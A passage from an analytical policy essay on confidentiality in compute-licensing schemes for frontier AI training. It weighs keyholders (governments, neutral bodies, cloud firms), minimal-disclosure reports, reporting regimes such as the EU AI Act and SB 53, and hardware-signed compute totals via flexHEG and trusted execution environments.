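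Nothing in these accounts suggests that officials misused information Anthropic had given them in confidence. The report came from Amazon. But the government ordered a shutdown about a day after a disputed finding, and it did not publish the order. A government keyholder that worked this way could refuse a training run because of something in the usage data, and the developer would not know whether the reason was safety, politics or a competitor's influence.

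Companies that fear their own government do not seem to refuse its requests, though. After the controls ended, Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its models, staff to help with testing and a share of its computing power. At the administration's request, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 Sol to customers the government had approved, according to ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026). One person told Axios that the episode had created a "de-facto licensing regime". Companies in that position are likely to take part in whatever the government asks for, but it is unclear whether they will volunteer more than they must.

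### A foreign government

The argument for confidentiality is strongest when the keyholder is a foreign government. It can pass a developer's figures to companies in its own country and use a run's end date to time an attempt to steal the finished model. In a war, it could also use a list of sites and their chip counts to choose targets.

The best-known precedent involves UNSCOM, the commission the UN Security Council set up after the 1991 Gulf War to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. It borrowed most of its inspectors from governments and depended on those governments for equipment and intelligence. In January 1999 several US newspapers reported that American agencies had used the inspections to eavesdrop on the Iraqi leadership. Two months later Barton Gellman of the *Washington Post*, drawing on US officials and documents, reported a separate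 operation. He wrote that for three years US intelligence had hidden listening equipment in the system that relayed video from the monitored sites, and had intercepted Iraqi military communications without UNSCOM's knowledge. US officials maintained that American help had served the inspections.

The inspectors had left Iraq in December 1998, just before four days of American and British air strikes, and Iraq did not let UN inspectors back in until November 2002. Espionage was not the only cause of the breakdown, since Iraq had obstructed inspections for years, but it supported Iraq's longstanding complaint that the inspectors were spies. A compute meter could attract a similar operation because it is a device that outsiders have to trust, installed inside a site they would otherwise struggle to enter. A spy may care more about that access than about the meter's readings.

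Suspicion of spying can do damage even without proof. Nvidia designed the H20, a slower chip, to comply with US export rules for China. On 31 July 2025, about two weeks after Nvidia announced that Washington would let sales resume, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned the company to explain alleged backdoors in the chip. It cited calls in the US Congress for location tracking in exported chips, and claimed that American experts had said the technology for tracking and remote shutdown was ready. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors or kill switches. The regulator published no evidence that they did, but Chinese authorities went on to discourage companies from buying the H20. China also wants its companies to buy Chinese chips, so the security concern may have been partly a pretext. Either way, the possibility that the H20 had a meter and an off-switch gave China a reason to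 object, and an approval scheme would require both.

Aarne and Petrie expect this kind of distrust. They mention speculation that the NSA deliberately weakened two US encryption standards, and propose that rival blocs design the security hardware together and justify each choice. Alternatively, each bloc could supply one of two security processors, and the chip would lock if their outputs differed. Both ideas address hidden functions in the hardware, but they don't limit what a foreign keyholder does with figures it receives legitimately.

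States might still join if they feared an uncontrolled race more than leaks. Aarne and Petrie model two blocs that can keep an AI agreement or break it. They conclude that a perceived chance of catastrophe of 10% or so could be enough to keep both sides in, if winning the race is worth about 1.5 times as much as the existing balance of power and the first to defect wins 75% of the time. A simplified version gives a similar answer. Let the existing balance be worth 1, let both losing and catastrophe be worth 0, and let $c$ be the chance of catastrophe in a race. Staying in is better when

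$$1 > (1-c) \times 0.75 \times 1.5$$

which holds when $c$ is above 11%. If leaks made membership worth 10% less, the left side would fall to 0.9 and $c$ would have to exceed 20%. The numbers are only illustrative, but they show how a leaky scheme could drive out a state that would otherwise have joined.

### A neutral body

An international agency or an independent auditor doesn't train models, so it has little to gain from a developer's figures. The danger comes from its staff, its funders and anyone who breaks into its computers. UNSCOM, too, was meant to be neutral. The UN body that replaced it hired its own inspectors instead of borrowing them from governments, which gave it more control over them. But a government can still recruit an agency's employee as a spy.

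Governments can also pressure the body from above. The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence is an independent division of the US Commerce Department. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that a White House office had recently been receiving informal reports from the centre's officials, at the government's request. A developer that agreed to share data with an independent tester might reasonably want to know who else reads the tester's reports.

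A central agency is also a convenient target, because one break-in could expose every developer's data. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), often suggested as a model for AI, admitted in 2012 that hackers had stolen the contact details of more than 100 nuclear experts from an old server. A theft of every large AI company's training plans would be much more serious.

Aarne and Petrie suggest stationing a representative of each major bloc at the plants that make the security hardware, which makes it harder for any one bloc to corrupt the process. If an agency did the same in the office that handles usage data, however, every bloc would have someone in a position to copy the data. The agency therefore has to choose between letting members check its work and keeping its files confidential from them, unless it can find a way for them to check the work without seeing the files.

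### Collusion and selective refusal

If a licence needs $k$ signatures from $n$ keyholders, any $n-k+1$ of them can block it by refusing. With five keyholders, this takes three refusals if the rules require three signatures, and two if they require four. If everyone must sign, a single keyholder can stop the run.

A quorum doesn't protect confidentiality, because any keyholder with the data can leak it alone. If each of five keyholders had an independent 5% chance of a leak in a given year, the chance of at least one leak would be $1 - 0.95^5$, or about 23%. With ten keyholders, it would be about 40%. Adding keyholders while still requiring three signatures therefore makes a leak more likely, though it also makes it harder for a few keyholders to block a run.

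Keyholders can also combine what they know. A cloud company that holds a key would already know how many chips its customer used and when. If another keyholder tells it that the run took $10^{26}$ FLOP, and the chips could have done $2.5 \times 10^{26}$ in that time, it can work out that the developer achieved 40% utilisation.

Aarne and Petrie worry more that states might collude over the rules. A large enough group could restrict a type of chip or model that only one country uses heavily, over a political dispute or to force that country to share its technology. If three approvers decide by majority, two can make demands of the third. Licences for individual devices carry an extra risk, because whoever issues them can shut down a single user.

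A keyholder could use usage data to follow a run's progress and refuse a licence when that would hurt the developer most. Suppose the example run of 58 days needs a new licence after day 50, when the developer has spent about $336 million at the rental price used earlier. If a keyholder refused, the developer wouldn't lose all of that, since it could save the partly trained model and wait. But it would be paying for idle chips while a competitor caught up.

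Not everyone would call such a refusal misuse. Aarne and Petrie also discuss a mutual veto as a way for states that are behind in AI to make the leaders slow down or share their models. On that view, the bargaining power is the purpose of the scheme. Developers and keyholders would have to agree in advance which reasons for refusal are legitimate, since a refusal over a trade dispute may look the same as one over safety.

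Aarne and Petrie suggest ways to limit the damage from unfair refusals. A majority could extend an existing permission when the approvers cannot agree on a new one. Alternatively, a signature from any one of several major states could be enough, so chips would stop only if all of those states refused. Small clusters could always be free to run anything. However, each of these safeguards also weakens the veto.

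### What states already know

One reply to the argument is that states already know much of this information. Aarne and Petrie expect intelligence agencies to look for unexplained buildings in satellite images, watch the movements of AI researchers and break into each other's networks. Chip makers' sales records and existing export paperwork would show where most AI chips are, because a fairly small number of multinational companies own the vast majority. The research group Epoch AI also publishes estimates of the capacity of large data centres, based on satellite images and building permits.

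The reply is largely right about the size of a cluster. Fifty thousand H100s need roughly 70 megawatts with cooling, and a site of that size is hard to hide. A foreign government that already has a good estimate of the chip count gains little from an official report of it.

A satellite image shows much less about what the chips are doing. The same building could be training one large model, running hundreds of experiments or answering customers' questions. It is also difficult to see from outside how heavily the chips are used, what share of the work goes to each run or when a run is planned to end, though a spy inside the company could find out. Espionage is also expensive. The United States and China can do a great deal of it, but a small state with a key, or a rival company, might first learn most of these facts from the approval process.

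Official data are also more useful than stolen data. A government can rely on a signed record without wondering whether its source was lying, and can cite it openly as grounds for refusing a licence. American satellites and spy planes watched Iraq constantly in the 1990s, but if the newspaper reports are right, US agencies still thought getting inside the inspectors' equipment was worth the risk.

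## Reporting only what the decision needs

Under minimal disclosure, the developer reports only the facts that the approval decision depends on, because a keyholder cannot misuse a figure it never receives. This differs from secrecy, where the keyholder receives the full record and promises not to pass it on, and from anonymity, where the keyholder receives the facts without the developer's name.

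Making requests anonymous would help little. Only a handful of companies can afford a run above $10^{26}$ FLOP, so keyholders could often guess who sent a request, and they would struggle to question an anonymous developer about its security. Most laws and proposals rely on the recipient's promise to keep the data secret, which protects the data as long as the recipient keeps that promise.

### The three answers keyholders need

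To approve a run and later check that the developer kept to the approval, keyholders need to know three things.

1. Is the run above the threshold? If $F$ is the run's total compute and $T$ the threshold, the answer is yes when $F > T$.
2. Is it the run they approved? The hash of the run's description has to match the hash in the licence, and the total has to stay within the amount $L$ that the licence permits, so $F \le L$.
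3. Is anything missing from the report? Some of the developer's chip time will always be unexplained. If the chips could have done $U$ FLOP in that time, an undeclared run above the threshold cannot be hiding there as long as $U < T$.

Each answer is yes or no, with no chip count, date, utilisation figure or information about the developer's products. Someone still has to examine those details to work out the answers, and keyholders would want it to be someone other than the developer.

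Completeness is the hardest of these to establish, because nothing in the report would show that the developer had left out a run. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, written for the AI Futures Project, a research group known for its AI forecasts, Lifland (2026) argues that checking almost any restriction on AI development, including approval before training runs, has two parts. Auditors have to confirm that the company is using the compute they can see as it claims, and that it has no compute they can't see.

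The percentage of compute that can safely go unexplained depends on the developer's size. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, a plan from the same group, Dean and Larsen (2026) estimate that thorough auditing could keep the error in a compute report to about 6%, even if the company tried hard to cheat. Suppose all of that error were hidden training. For a developer with 50,000 chips, 6% is 3,000 chips, which at 40% utilisation would need more than two and a half years to reach $10^{26}$ FLOP. For a developer with a million of the same chips, 6% is 60,000 chips, which would reach it in 48 days. Keyholders should therefore set the tolerance in FLOP rather than as a percentage. They also have to add up unexplained compute across reports, since a hidden run can span several.

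### Yes-or-no answers, bands, shares and delay

Even if every answer is yes or no, keyholders who ask about each run separately can count the developer's runs. They could instead ask whether every run above the threshold had a licence and stayed within it, which takes one answer however many runs there were.

A licence must state a limit $L$, but $L$ can be a round number. A developer planning a run of $1.2 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP could apply for the same licence as for any other run between $1 \times 10^{26}$ and $2 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP. The approval threshold must lie at the edge of a band, because a band that spanned it would not show whether the run needs approval.

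Bands hide a model's size less well than they hide its compute. Under the Chinchilla ratio, the number of parameters grows with the square root of compute. A band from $10^{26}$ to $10^{27}$ FLOP spans a factor of ten in compute but only about three in parameters, from 0.9 trillion to 2.9 trillion. A band that wide also weakens the approval, because a developer that described a run of $1.2 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP could make it eight times larger without seeking new approval.

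Some companies report the percentage of their compute that goes to a type of work instead of the amount. Anthropic did this voluntarily in September 2026 in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026), safety work took about 6% of the company's research and development compute in one week of July, and work led by AI took about 12%.

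Anyone who knows the total can turn a share back into an amount. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If half of that went to research and development, the 6% for safety would be roughly $300 million a quarter. The half is a guess, and a rival would have to make a similar one, so shares give some protection. But they work better for rules about how a company divides its compute than for a threshold, which is an absolute amount.

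Delaying reports mainly protects a developer's schedule. Keyholders need the approval request before a run starts, but the report on how the run went can come later. A run of $1.2 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP takes the example cluster 69 days, so figures reported at least three months late would reach keyholders only after the run had ended. They would still reveal the developer's scale, because a chip count from three months ago is a good guide to the present one. The drawback is that keyholders would also discover a breach three months late, when the model may already exist. Delay is safer if the chips enforce the licence's limit during the run.

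### Cloud companies as filters

An intermediary, most obviously the cloud company that rents out the chips, can also see the whole record and pass on only what the keyholders need. Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed in 2023 that cloud companies should identify and report their largest AI customers, much as banks have to know their customers. The following year, Heim and colleagues developed the idea into a scheme in which cloud companies secure their systems, keep records, verify what customers declare and, in some cases, cut off customers who break the rules.

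A cloud company could report that a customer's training job had passed $10^{26}$ FLOP and keep the bills and machine readings to itself. It has most of that information anyway, so nobody new would learn the details. Governments already use other private companies in a similar way. Airlines keep passenger records, check identities and refuse to let some people board, and banks keep records of transactions and act to stop illicit ones.

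The arrangement works less well for the largest developers, because some own their data centres and others have close ties to a single provider. Heim and colleagues want the rules to cover a company's use of its own chips as well, so that a developer can't avoid them by classing its work as internal. But a company that reports on itself is not an independent filter. A provider may also compete with its customer, as Amazon does with Anthropic.

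Runs split across several providers are another difficulty. If a developer divided $1.2 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP equally between two cloud companies, each would see only $6 \times 10^{25}$ and neither would report anything. Regulators could require reports on every job above $10^{25}$ FLOP and add them up centrally. The developer would then need at least a dozen providers to avoid being reported, but the regulators would learn about many runs that were too small to need approval.

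Heim and colleagues say a provider can't yet check what data went into a model, or whether the developer ran a particular safety test, without access to the customer's code and data.

### Reporting duties in law and in proposals

Lawmakers and researchers have combined these methods in different ways. The European Union's AI Act and California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) are in force. A 2024 US rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2024), the Commerce Department's export control agency, never got beyond a draft. Dean and Larsen's plan and the proposals from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, date from 2026. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), published in August, describes a system of filings on how developers use AI to build new models. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* that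 ARI called for such disclosure in October.

| Regime | Compute information | Timing | Recipient | Secrecy rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | That a model is, or will be, above $10^{25}$ FLOP; on request, also total compute, training time and model size | Within two weeks | European Commission | Officials must protect trade secrets; the Commission publishes a list of the models |
| Draft US rule, 2024 | Runs above $10^{26}$ operations and very fast clusters, past and planned | Every quarter | Commerce Department | Confidential |
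| California's SB 53 | No compute report | Safety documents when a model comes out; risk summaries every three months | The public and a state office | Developers may redact trade secrets |
| ARI's August blueprint | Share of research compute that AI uses on its own | Every quarter, and within four business days of a major change | Federal regulator | Confidential; the regulator publishes only combined figures and some safety summaries |
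| Dean and Larsen's plan | Share of compute for each purpose | About every two weeks | The public | The detailed log stays with the company and its auditor |

The EU's notification duty comes closest to requiring only a yes-or-no answer. Article 52 of the AI Act gives a developer two weeks to give notice after its model meets the condition, or after the developer knows that it will. The example cluster passes $10^{25}$ FLOP in under six days, but because developers allocate compute in advance, the two weeks will often begin before training does. The notice needs only enough information to show that the model meets the condition. Article 78, on confidentiality, requires authorities to request only strictly necessary data. The documentation that the Commission can request still includes most of the figures that developers now withhold from the public.

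The draft US rule would have required much more. It came out of Executive Order 14110, which, according to the law firm Freshfields, covered even companies that had only shown an intention to develop powerful models with both civilian and military uses. Arnold & Porter (2024) says developers would have reported each quarter on the past three months and on their plans for about the next six. Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* (2024) adds that the bureau would then send questions about security, safety testing and the models themselves. Developers would have had 30 days to answer, and seven days for each further round of questions.

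The draft rule would have required a company that had reported a run to confirm for seven more quarters that it had no others to declare (ETO AGORA, an archive of AI laws, reproduces the text). Even from that confirmation, a reader would have learned that the company planned no run above the threshold in the coming months. The president revoked the order in January 2025, before the bureau had issued a final rule, but some companies had already completed a mandatory survey in January 2024, according to Wilson Sonsini, another law firm.

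SB 53 uses compute only to decide which companies it covers. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the law's approach as trusting companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while giving public bodies the means to check it. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) finds that all three centre on transparency, safety plans and incident reports. A rival learns little about a developer's chips from such documents. A keyholder could not use them to enforce a compute threshold, but might find them more useful than a FLOP count when deciding whether a run is safe.

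ARI modelled its filings on the quarterly and urgent reports that US companies make to the financial regulator. Its August blueprint covers developers that have trained or begun to train a model with at least $10^{26}$ FLOP and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. These developers would keep more detailed records than they file, and the government or an approved examiner could inspect those records if a filing raised questions. Under the blueprint, no developer would face a penalty for a truthful disclosure alone, which should reduce the temptation to lie. This protection isn't possible in an approval scheme, because a developer that truthfully reports a run above the threshold may lose permission to do it.

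The current US framework is secret, so outsiders can't compare it with any of these. Conner's list of open questions includes even which models the framework covers.

### A detailed log behind the published percentages

Lifland calls the reports in the AI Futures Project's plan "verified compute allocation disclosures." A company regularly reports how it divides its compute between uses, and an outside auditor checks the report. The plan aims to make it possible to slow AI research down, so it has no threshold for individual runs. But it shows most clearly how much less detail a report can contain than the record behind it.

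Dean and Larsen want the company to log everything its chips do. For a research job, the log would contain the person responsible, chip type, chip-hours, dates, code and datasets, with links to any other jobs and AI agents the job started. For a customer's request, it would contain the account, the model, the number of tokens and whether the exchange feeds into training. It would also contain the full transcript, unless the customer has an agreement that the company keeps no data.

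AI systems and human reviewers then sort the jobs by purpose, convert the hours on different chips into a common unit, and add them up. In Dean and Larsen's invented example, the company would publish how it had used its compute: 64% for research to make models more capable, 4% for other research, 19% for serving customers, 2% for customer requests that also fed into training, 4% for misuse checks, and 7% idle.

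Alongside the percentages, the company would publish a few other things, including its conversion ratios and a description of perhaps 30 research projects that are not meant to make models more capable. A rival could tell from the ratios which types of chip the company uses. The company would choose the projects at random, weighted by compute, so its largest safety projects would be the most likely to appear.

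The company can publish so little only because an auditor sees almost everything. Lifland considers the auditor's check essential and publication merely desirable, so a company could in principle send the percentages to keyholders alone. Giving an auditor this much access is reasonable for a developer that mainly fears its rivals and trusts the auditor. It is riskier for a developer that fears a foreign intelligence service, because an auditor with access to code, datasets and customers' conversations is a far more attractive target than a keyholder with a few percentages.

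Developers may be more willing to accept this than their secrecy towards the public suggests. Anthropic plans to host evaluators from several outside organisations and give them access comparable to what its own risk assessment teams have. It has not offered the same access to a competitor or a foreign government.

### The example run under two of the regimes

Suppose the developer has five separate clusters of 50,000 chips each. One of them will start a run of $1.2 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP on 1 September and finish it around 9 November. Under the draft US rule, the developer would have to include the run in its notice of 15 July, about seven weeks before the start. If a rival obtained the developer's filings, it would learn:

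- that the developer planned a run above $10^{26}$ FLOP within about six months;
- roughly when it had made the plan, if the run was not in the April notice;
- how it protects its models from theft and what its safety tests had found, if the rival also obtained the answers to the bureau's questions.

The rival would not necessarily learn the number of chips. Each cluster's peak speed is half the threshold at which the rule required a separate report.

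Under Dean and Larsen's plan, the rival would simply read the published percentages. Using their invented figures and a total of 250,000 chips, which it could estimate from satellite images, it would learn:

- that the developer was using about 160,000 chips' worth of compute to make its models more capable and about 50,000 to serve customers;
- within a few weeks, that the developer had changed its priorities, because taking 50,000 chips away from customers for the run would add 20 percentage points to the research share;
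- which types of chip it uses and what some of its safety projects are about.

If the chips had been running experiments before the training run began, the percentages would barely change, and neither the rival nor the keyholders might notice the run. At 40% utilisation, 160,000 chips do about $7.7 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP in two weeks, so they could complete a run of $10^{26}$ FLOP in 18 days. But hundreds of small experiments could produce the same 64%. An auditor with the full log could add a yes-or-no answer on whether any run crossed the threshold with little extra work, since the log records which jobs belong together.

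The plan reveals more about the developer's business than the draft rule does, but less about the run. It makes the business information public, while the draft rule discloses details of the run only to a government that has promised to keep them confidential.

### When the recipient is the adversary

That promise is narrow. Skadden (2024), also a law firm, summarises the draft rule as treating submissions as confidential and protecting them against public disclosure. This would stop a journalist or a rival from requesting the file, but the government could still use it for other purposes. Wilson Sonsini notes that the draft raised the possibility of government funding for AI based on the data. A developer's report on its training plans could then help officials decide whether to subsidise its competitors.

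People other than the official recipient may also see the data. PBS News described informal reports from the Commerce Department's AI centre to a White House office. Those reports stayed within one government, so a rule against public disclosure might not prevent similar ones.

Secrecy laws deter leaks by threatening punishment, which works only if somebody can notice a leak, trace it to a person and bring that person before a court. If a recipient uses the information itself instead of passing it on, there is no leak to notice. If a rival with a key reads a developer's request and then brings its own release forward by a month, the developer can't easily prove that the request was the reason. A law can also forbid such use, but a court would still have to establish why the rival moved its release.

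Even proof may not help against a foreign government. States are generally immune from each other's courts when they act as governments, and a state is unlikely to prosecute its own officials for passing on information it told them to collect. The other parties could expel that state from the scheme, but it would keep what it learned.

A developer that expects a keyholder to be hostile has to leave the damaging facts out of the report, or have the chips sign only a total, without the figures behind it. But a hostile keyholder would learn from even the shortest approval request that a large run was coming.

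## Signed totals from the chips instead of detailed records

If the chips added up their own work and signed only the total, the developer would not have to show its usage record to anyone, even an auditor. A signed total that leaves out the individual entries is called an aggregated attestation. Petrie and colleagues have worked out in some detail how chips could produce one. In their system, called a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (flexHEG), each AI chip's enclosure also contains a second processor, the guarantee processor.

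### Receipts that travel with the results

The guarantee processor sits between the AI chip and the rest of the cluster, so everything the chip sends or receives passes through it. It counts the chip's operations, and it encrypts and signs all outgoing data. Sensors in the enclosure wipe the signing key if anyone tries to break in.

When a chip passes on a result, such as its corrections to the model at the end of a training step, the guarantee processor attaches a receipt showing how much computation went into that result. If chips A, B and C contributed $X$, $Y$ and $Z$ FLOP to a finished model, the processors can then produce a combined receipt showing only the sum, $X+Y+Z$. From that, they can produce another showing only that the sum is less than a limit $L$. Keyholders would receive this last receipt and check its signature.

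Adding up the receipts is difficult because chips in a training run pass results back and forth. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, show how a single running count can count the same work twice. One chip does 2,000 FLOP of work and sends the result to a second chip, which does another 1,000 and sends it back with a count of 3,000. The first chip adds this to its own 2,000 and gets 5,000, although the two chips have done only 3,000 in total.

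The proposed solution is a log with a separate entry for each chip. When a result arrives, the guarantee processor compares the attached log with its own and keeps the higher figure for each chip. The table shows an example in which three chips work on a result in turn. Its figures are in arbitrary units.

| Step | Log | Sum of the log | Single running count |
|---|---|---|---|
| A does 5 units and sends the result to B | A 5 | 5 | 5 |
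| B does 3 units and sends the result to C | A 5, B 3 | 8 | 8 |
| C does 4 units and sends the result back to A | A 5, B 3, C 4 | 12 | 12 |
| A does 2 more units and finishes the model | A 7, B 3, C 4 | 14 | 19 |

In the last step, A's first 5 units are already in the log, so its processor adds only the 2 new ones. A single count would include those 5 twice, because it would add the incoming 12 to the 5 that A had counted before. If the limit were 20 units, keyholders would learn that the model took less than 20, but not that the total was 14, that three chips did the work or that A did half of it.

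A log entry takes up about 30 bytes, so a log for the example cluster of 50,000 chips would need about 1.5 megabytes, which is small compared with the gigabytes that chips in a large run already exchange. But a log that lists every chip and how much it did is itself a short usage record. Petrie and Aarne want any data leaving a run to carry a signed certificate with the full log, so that later work can build on that data without double counting. The developer would have to encrypt the certificate or keep it in-house, because anyone who read it could count the chips.

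### Which operations belong to a run

Keyholders learn little from a developer's total compute across all its chips. The example cluster does $10^{26}$ FLOP in 58 days whatever it is working on, and a developer with five such clusters does that much in 12 days. Large developers' totals will always exceed the threshold, so the claim has to be about each run: no result from these chips took more than $T$ FLOP, except under a licence.

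Keyholders also need to know that the receipts cover everything the chips did. The developer can show this through compute accounting, adding up the receipts for all its work and comparing the total with what the chips could have done. Guarantee processors can also sign for idle chips. Undeclared chips produce no receipts, so keyholders need other ways to find them.

Petrie and Aarne count any computation that could have influenced a run's result as part of that run, however the developer labels it. If a second job uses the output of the first, its receipt includes the first job's compute.

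The method tends to overcount. A chip's counter covers everything the chip has done since it last powered on, so a chip used for a month to answer customers' questions would add that month's computation to the total for the next training run it joined. To avoid this, the design requires the operator to switch every chip off and on again before a run, which erases the chip's memory and makes the guarantee processor start a new log entry at zero. Some overcounting is acceptable for a claim of "less than $L$", since the true figure can only be lower, but overcounting can also push harmless work over the threshold.

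This would happen constantly with finished models. Suppose a developer uses $1.2 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP to train a model under a licence, then another $10^{21}$ to adapt it for customer service. The receipts for the adapted version and every later version would be above the threshold. Keyholders would have to approve each minor update unless the original licence also covered versions derived from the model.

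Distillation, in which a small model learns from a large model's answers, raises the same issue. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a distilled model's total includes the compute used to make the original model as well as the compute used for distillation, according to the legal blog Technology's Legal Edge. A guarantee processor that followed the causal rule would also count both. But taken literally, the rule would also add the compute used to make any AI system that wrote some of the training code, and before long nearly every run at a large developer would exceed the threshold. The rule needs a cut-off, which the published design does not include.

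The count can also be too low. Petrie and Aarne concede that their log may leave out work on messages that a chip never sends, such as failed attempts at synthetic reasoning. It could also miss attempts that a developer discards in reinforcement learning, and it is unclear whether those should count. According to PPC Land, the Commission's test is whether computation directly contributes to updating the model's parameters, which a discarded attempt arguably doesn't. But if a developer keeps one attempt in ten, counting them all makes the total for this part of the run ten times larger. Developers and keyholders would have to settle the question before anyone programmed the chips.

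### Earlier work brought in as data

The tracing works only while results stay among chips with guarantee processors. The developer in the first section loads a half-trained model into a new job to stay below the threshold. The count continues if the developer loads the model with its signed log, but restarts from zero if the developer strips off the log and presents the file as training data.

Such a file would be easy to hide. A trillion-parameter model takes up about 2 terabytes at two bytes per parameter, less than 3% of the 70 terabytes of text in the example run. Petrie and Aarne suggest two defences.

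One is an audit, in which the guarantee processor records the hash and size of all data that enters from outside, and an auditor later inspects the data with that hash and confirms that people produced it. The auditor could check a random sample. If 2 of the 70 terabytes were a disguised model, a sample of 200 pieces would miss it only about 0.3% of the time, as long as the auditor could tell the disguised pieces from real text. The system could let in small amounts of unexplained data, but it would log them to keep the total small. Text written by another AI model would need its own receipt.

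This kind of audit requires showing an outsider the training data, which many developers guard at least as closely as their chip counts. The other defence, delay, avoids this. The auditor only has to confirm that it saw the data's hash some time ago, or the developer can prove the hash's age by having published it on a public blockchain. In Petrie and Aarne's example, the chips stop each run at $10^{26}$ FLOP and accept only data whose hash is at least three months old. A developer would then need more than two years to reach $10^{27}$ FLOP by restarting from its own half-trained models. A delay of a few seconds might be enough to stop a developer from splitting a run into parallel jobs, because chips that train one model together have to exchange results constantly.

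A three-month delay reveals almost nothing about the data, but it is impractical for a model that learns by browsing live websites or talking to users, which cannot wait three months for each reply. Developers would probably need to use the delay for their stored text and an audit or a strict size limit for everything else. Petrie and colleagues call their mechanisms "rough sketches" and list smuggled compute among the open problems, but expect it to be solvable.

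The guarantee processor's software is also a risk, because whoever can change it can change what the chips report. Petrie and Aarne propose that the processor accept an update only if $k$ of $n$ named parties have signed it. If those parties were the keyholders, any $k$ of them could approve an update that makes the chips report the full log instead of just "less than $L$". Petrie and colleagues doubt that early versions could rule out such updates in advance. They suggest using the chips mainly to verify claims and letting no one force an update on the owner. A developer could then refuse an update it disliked, but keyholders would have to rely more on detecting violations than on blocking them.

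### What a sum hides

A signed total for one run hides the chip count, the dates, the utilisation and everything else in the billions of readings behind it. But a rival who sees the total can estimate the developer's budget and perhaps the size of the model, so the last stage, which replaces the figure with the statement "less than $L$", is important. Cryptographic commitments and range proofs can do that stage without guarantee processors, but they still need trustworthy readings.

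Another idea is to pool several developers' figures and publish only the sum, which would suit an agreement that limited a whole country's computing. But this can give each developer very little protection. Suppose three developers used 9 units in total. One that used 4 can work out that the other two used 5 between them. If it also knows that one of those two was idle, perhaps for data centre repairs, it knows that the other used all 5. Signatures and encryption cannot prevent this, because the developer needs only the published total and what it already knows.

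In a pool of $n$ developers, each one can work out the sum of the others' figures from the total, and any $n-1$ who share their figures can work out the last one exactly. A large pool helps less if one or two members dominate it. Statistics offices face the same problem when they publish industry totals. A common test is whether the second-largest contributor could estimate the largest one's figure too closely, say to within 15%. If the three developers used 5, 3.5 and 0.5 units, the second-largest could subtract its own 3.5 from the total of 9 and get 5.5, only 10% above the largest one's true figure.

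The industry from the section on keyholders, with shares of 40%, 25%, 15%, 12% and 8%, would pass this test. The second-largest developer would know only that the other four had 75% together, nearly twice the leader's actual share. But rivals have other information. If satellite images suggested that the three smallest developers had between 30% and 40% together, the second-largest could put the leader's share between 35% and 45%. A series of totals reveals more than a single total, since a reader can subtract each total from the next.

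Pooling also does not help enforce a threshold on the size of individual runs, because a total of 9 units could come from nine runs of 1 unit or one run of 9. To make approval decisions, keyholders need a separate statement about each run, or one statement that covers every run without adding them together.

### What a trusted execution environment can attest

FlexHEG is still a proposal. Petrie and Aarne aimed for deployment by 2027 and thought a serious outside effort to develop it would cost $10 million to $100 million. In *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, Ammann and Dalrymple, who helped to write the original proposal, call for a publicly backed research programme to build this kind of hardware.

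The closest technology on the market is the trusted execution environment (TEE), an isolated part of a processor that keeps data from the machine's operator and can attest to the code it runs. Cloud companies use it to assure customers that cloud staff cannot read their data. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) considers whether it could also be used to check compliance with AI agreements. Gloria Z wrote the study on a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has proposed a treaty to restrict AI development.

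When a protected environment starts, the hardware takes a hash of the software it has loaded. On request, it signs a report that contains:

- the hash of the software;
- details of the hardware and its firmware (the built-in low-level software), including version numbers;
- a random number chosen by the person asking, so that the operator cannot send an old report.

The signing key is unique to the chip, and a certificate from the chip's maker confirms that the key is genuine. In confidential mode, an AI chip adds its own report. According to *PAL*M* (2026), which uses the technology to prove facts about AI models, an H100 attests to its start-up code, its firmware and whether confidential mode is on.

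None of this counts FLOP, so to get a signed total, the developer and keyholders would have to agree on a small, public metering program. The developer would run it on its usage record in the protected environment, and the program would add up the readings and release only a yes or no. Keyholders would compare the hash in the attestation with the hash of the agreed program. A match would show that the program did the sum correctly, but not that the developer had given it true readings. For that, the chips would have to sign the readings themselves.

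The confidential mode restricts some of the tools that could supply these readings. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports that Nvidia disables precise timers and detailed profiling of the chip's work in this mode, because both can leak protected data. Gloria Z points out that attackers have used performance counters, another obvious source of readings for a meter, to extract secrets from protected environments. A metering program would need its own approved access to the readings, and its designers would have to make sure that nobody else could use that access.

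### Support for many chips

Two papers report that the confidential mode on Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100's, supports work spread over several chips. As recently as April 2026, Ansari had written that the confidential mode on AI chips did not support this. In *The Serialized Bridge*, Yin and Wang (2026) tested a server whose operator can divide its eight B300 chips into protected groups of one, two, four or eight. They ran work on groups of two and confirmed that groups of four started correctly, but a software bug stopped them from running work on all eight.

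Asad and Grunseid did train models on eight chips, using a server with the closely related B200. The confidential mode slowed training by 10% to 13%, entirely because the chips had to encrypt what they sent each other. The arithmetic ran at almost full speed. With the same slowdown, the example run would take about a week longer and cost roughly $50 million more at the rental price used earlier. Both pairs of authors work for companies that sell confidential computing, so they have a reason to present the technology favorably, though they also report its gaps.

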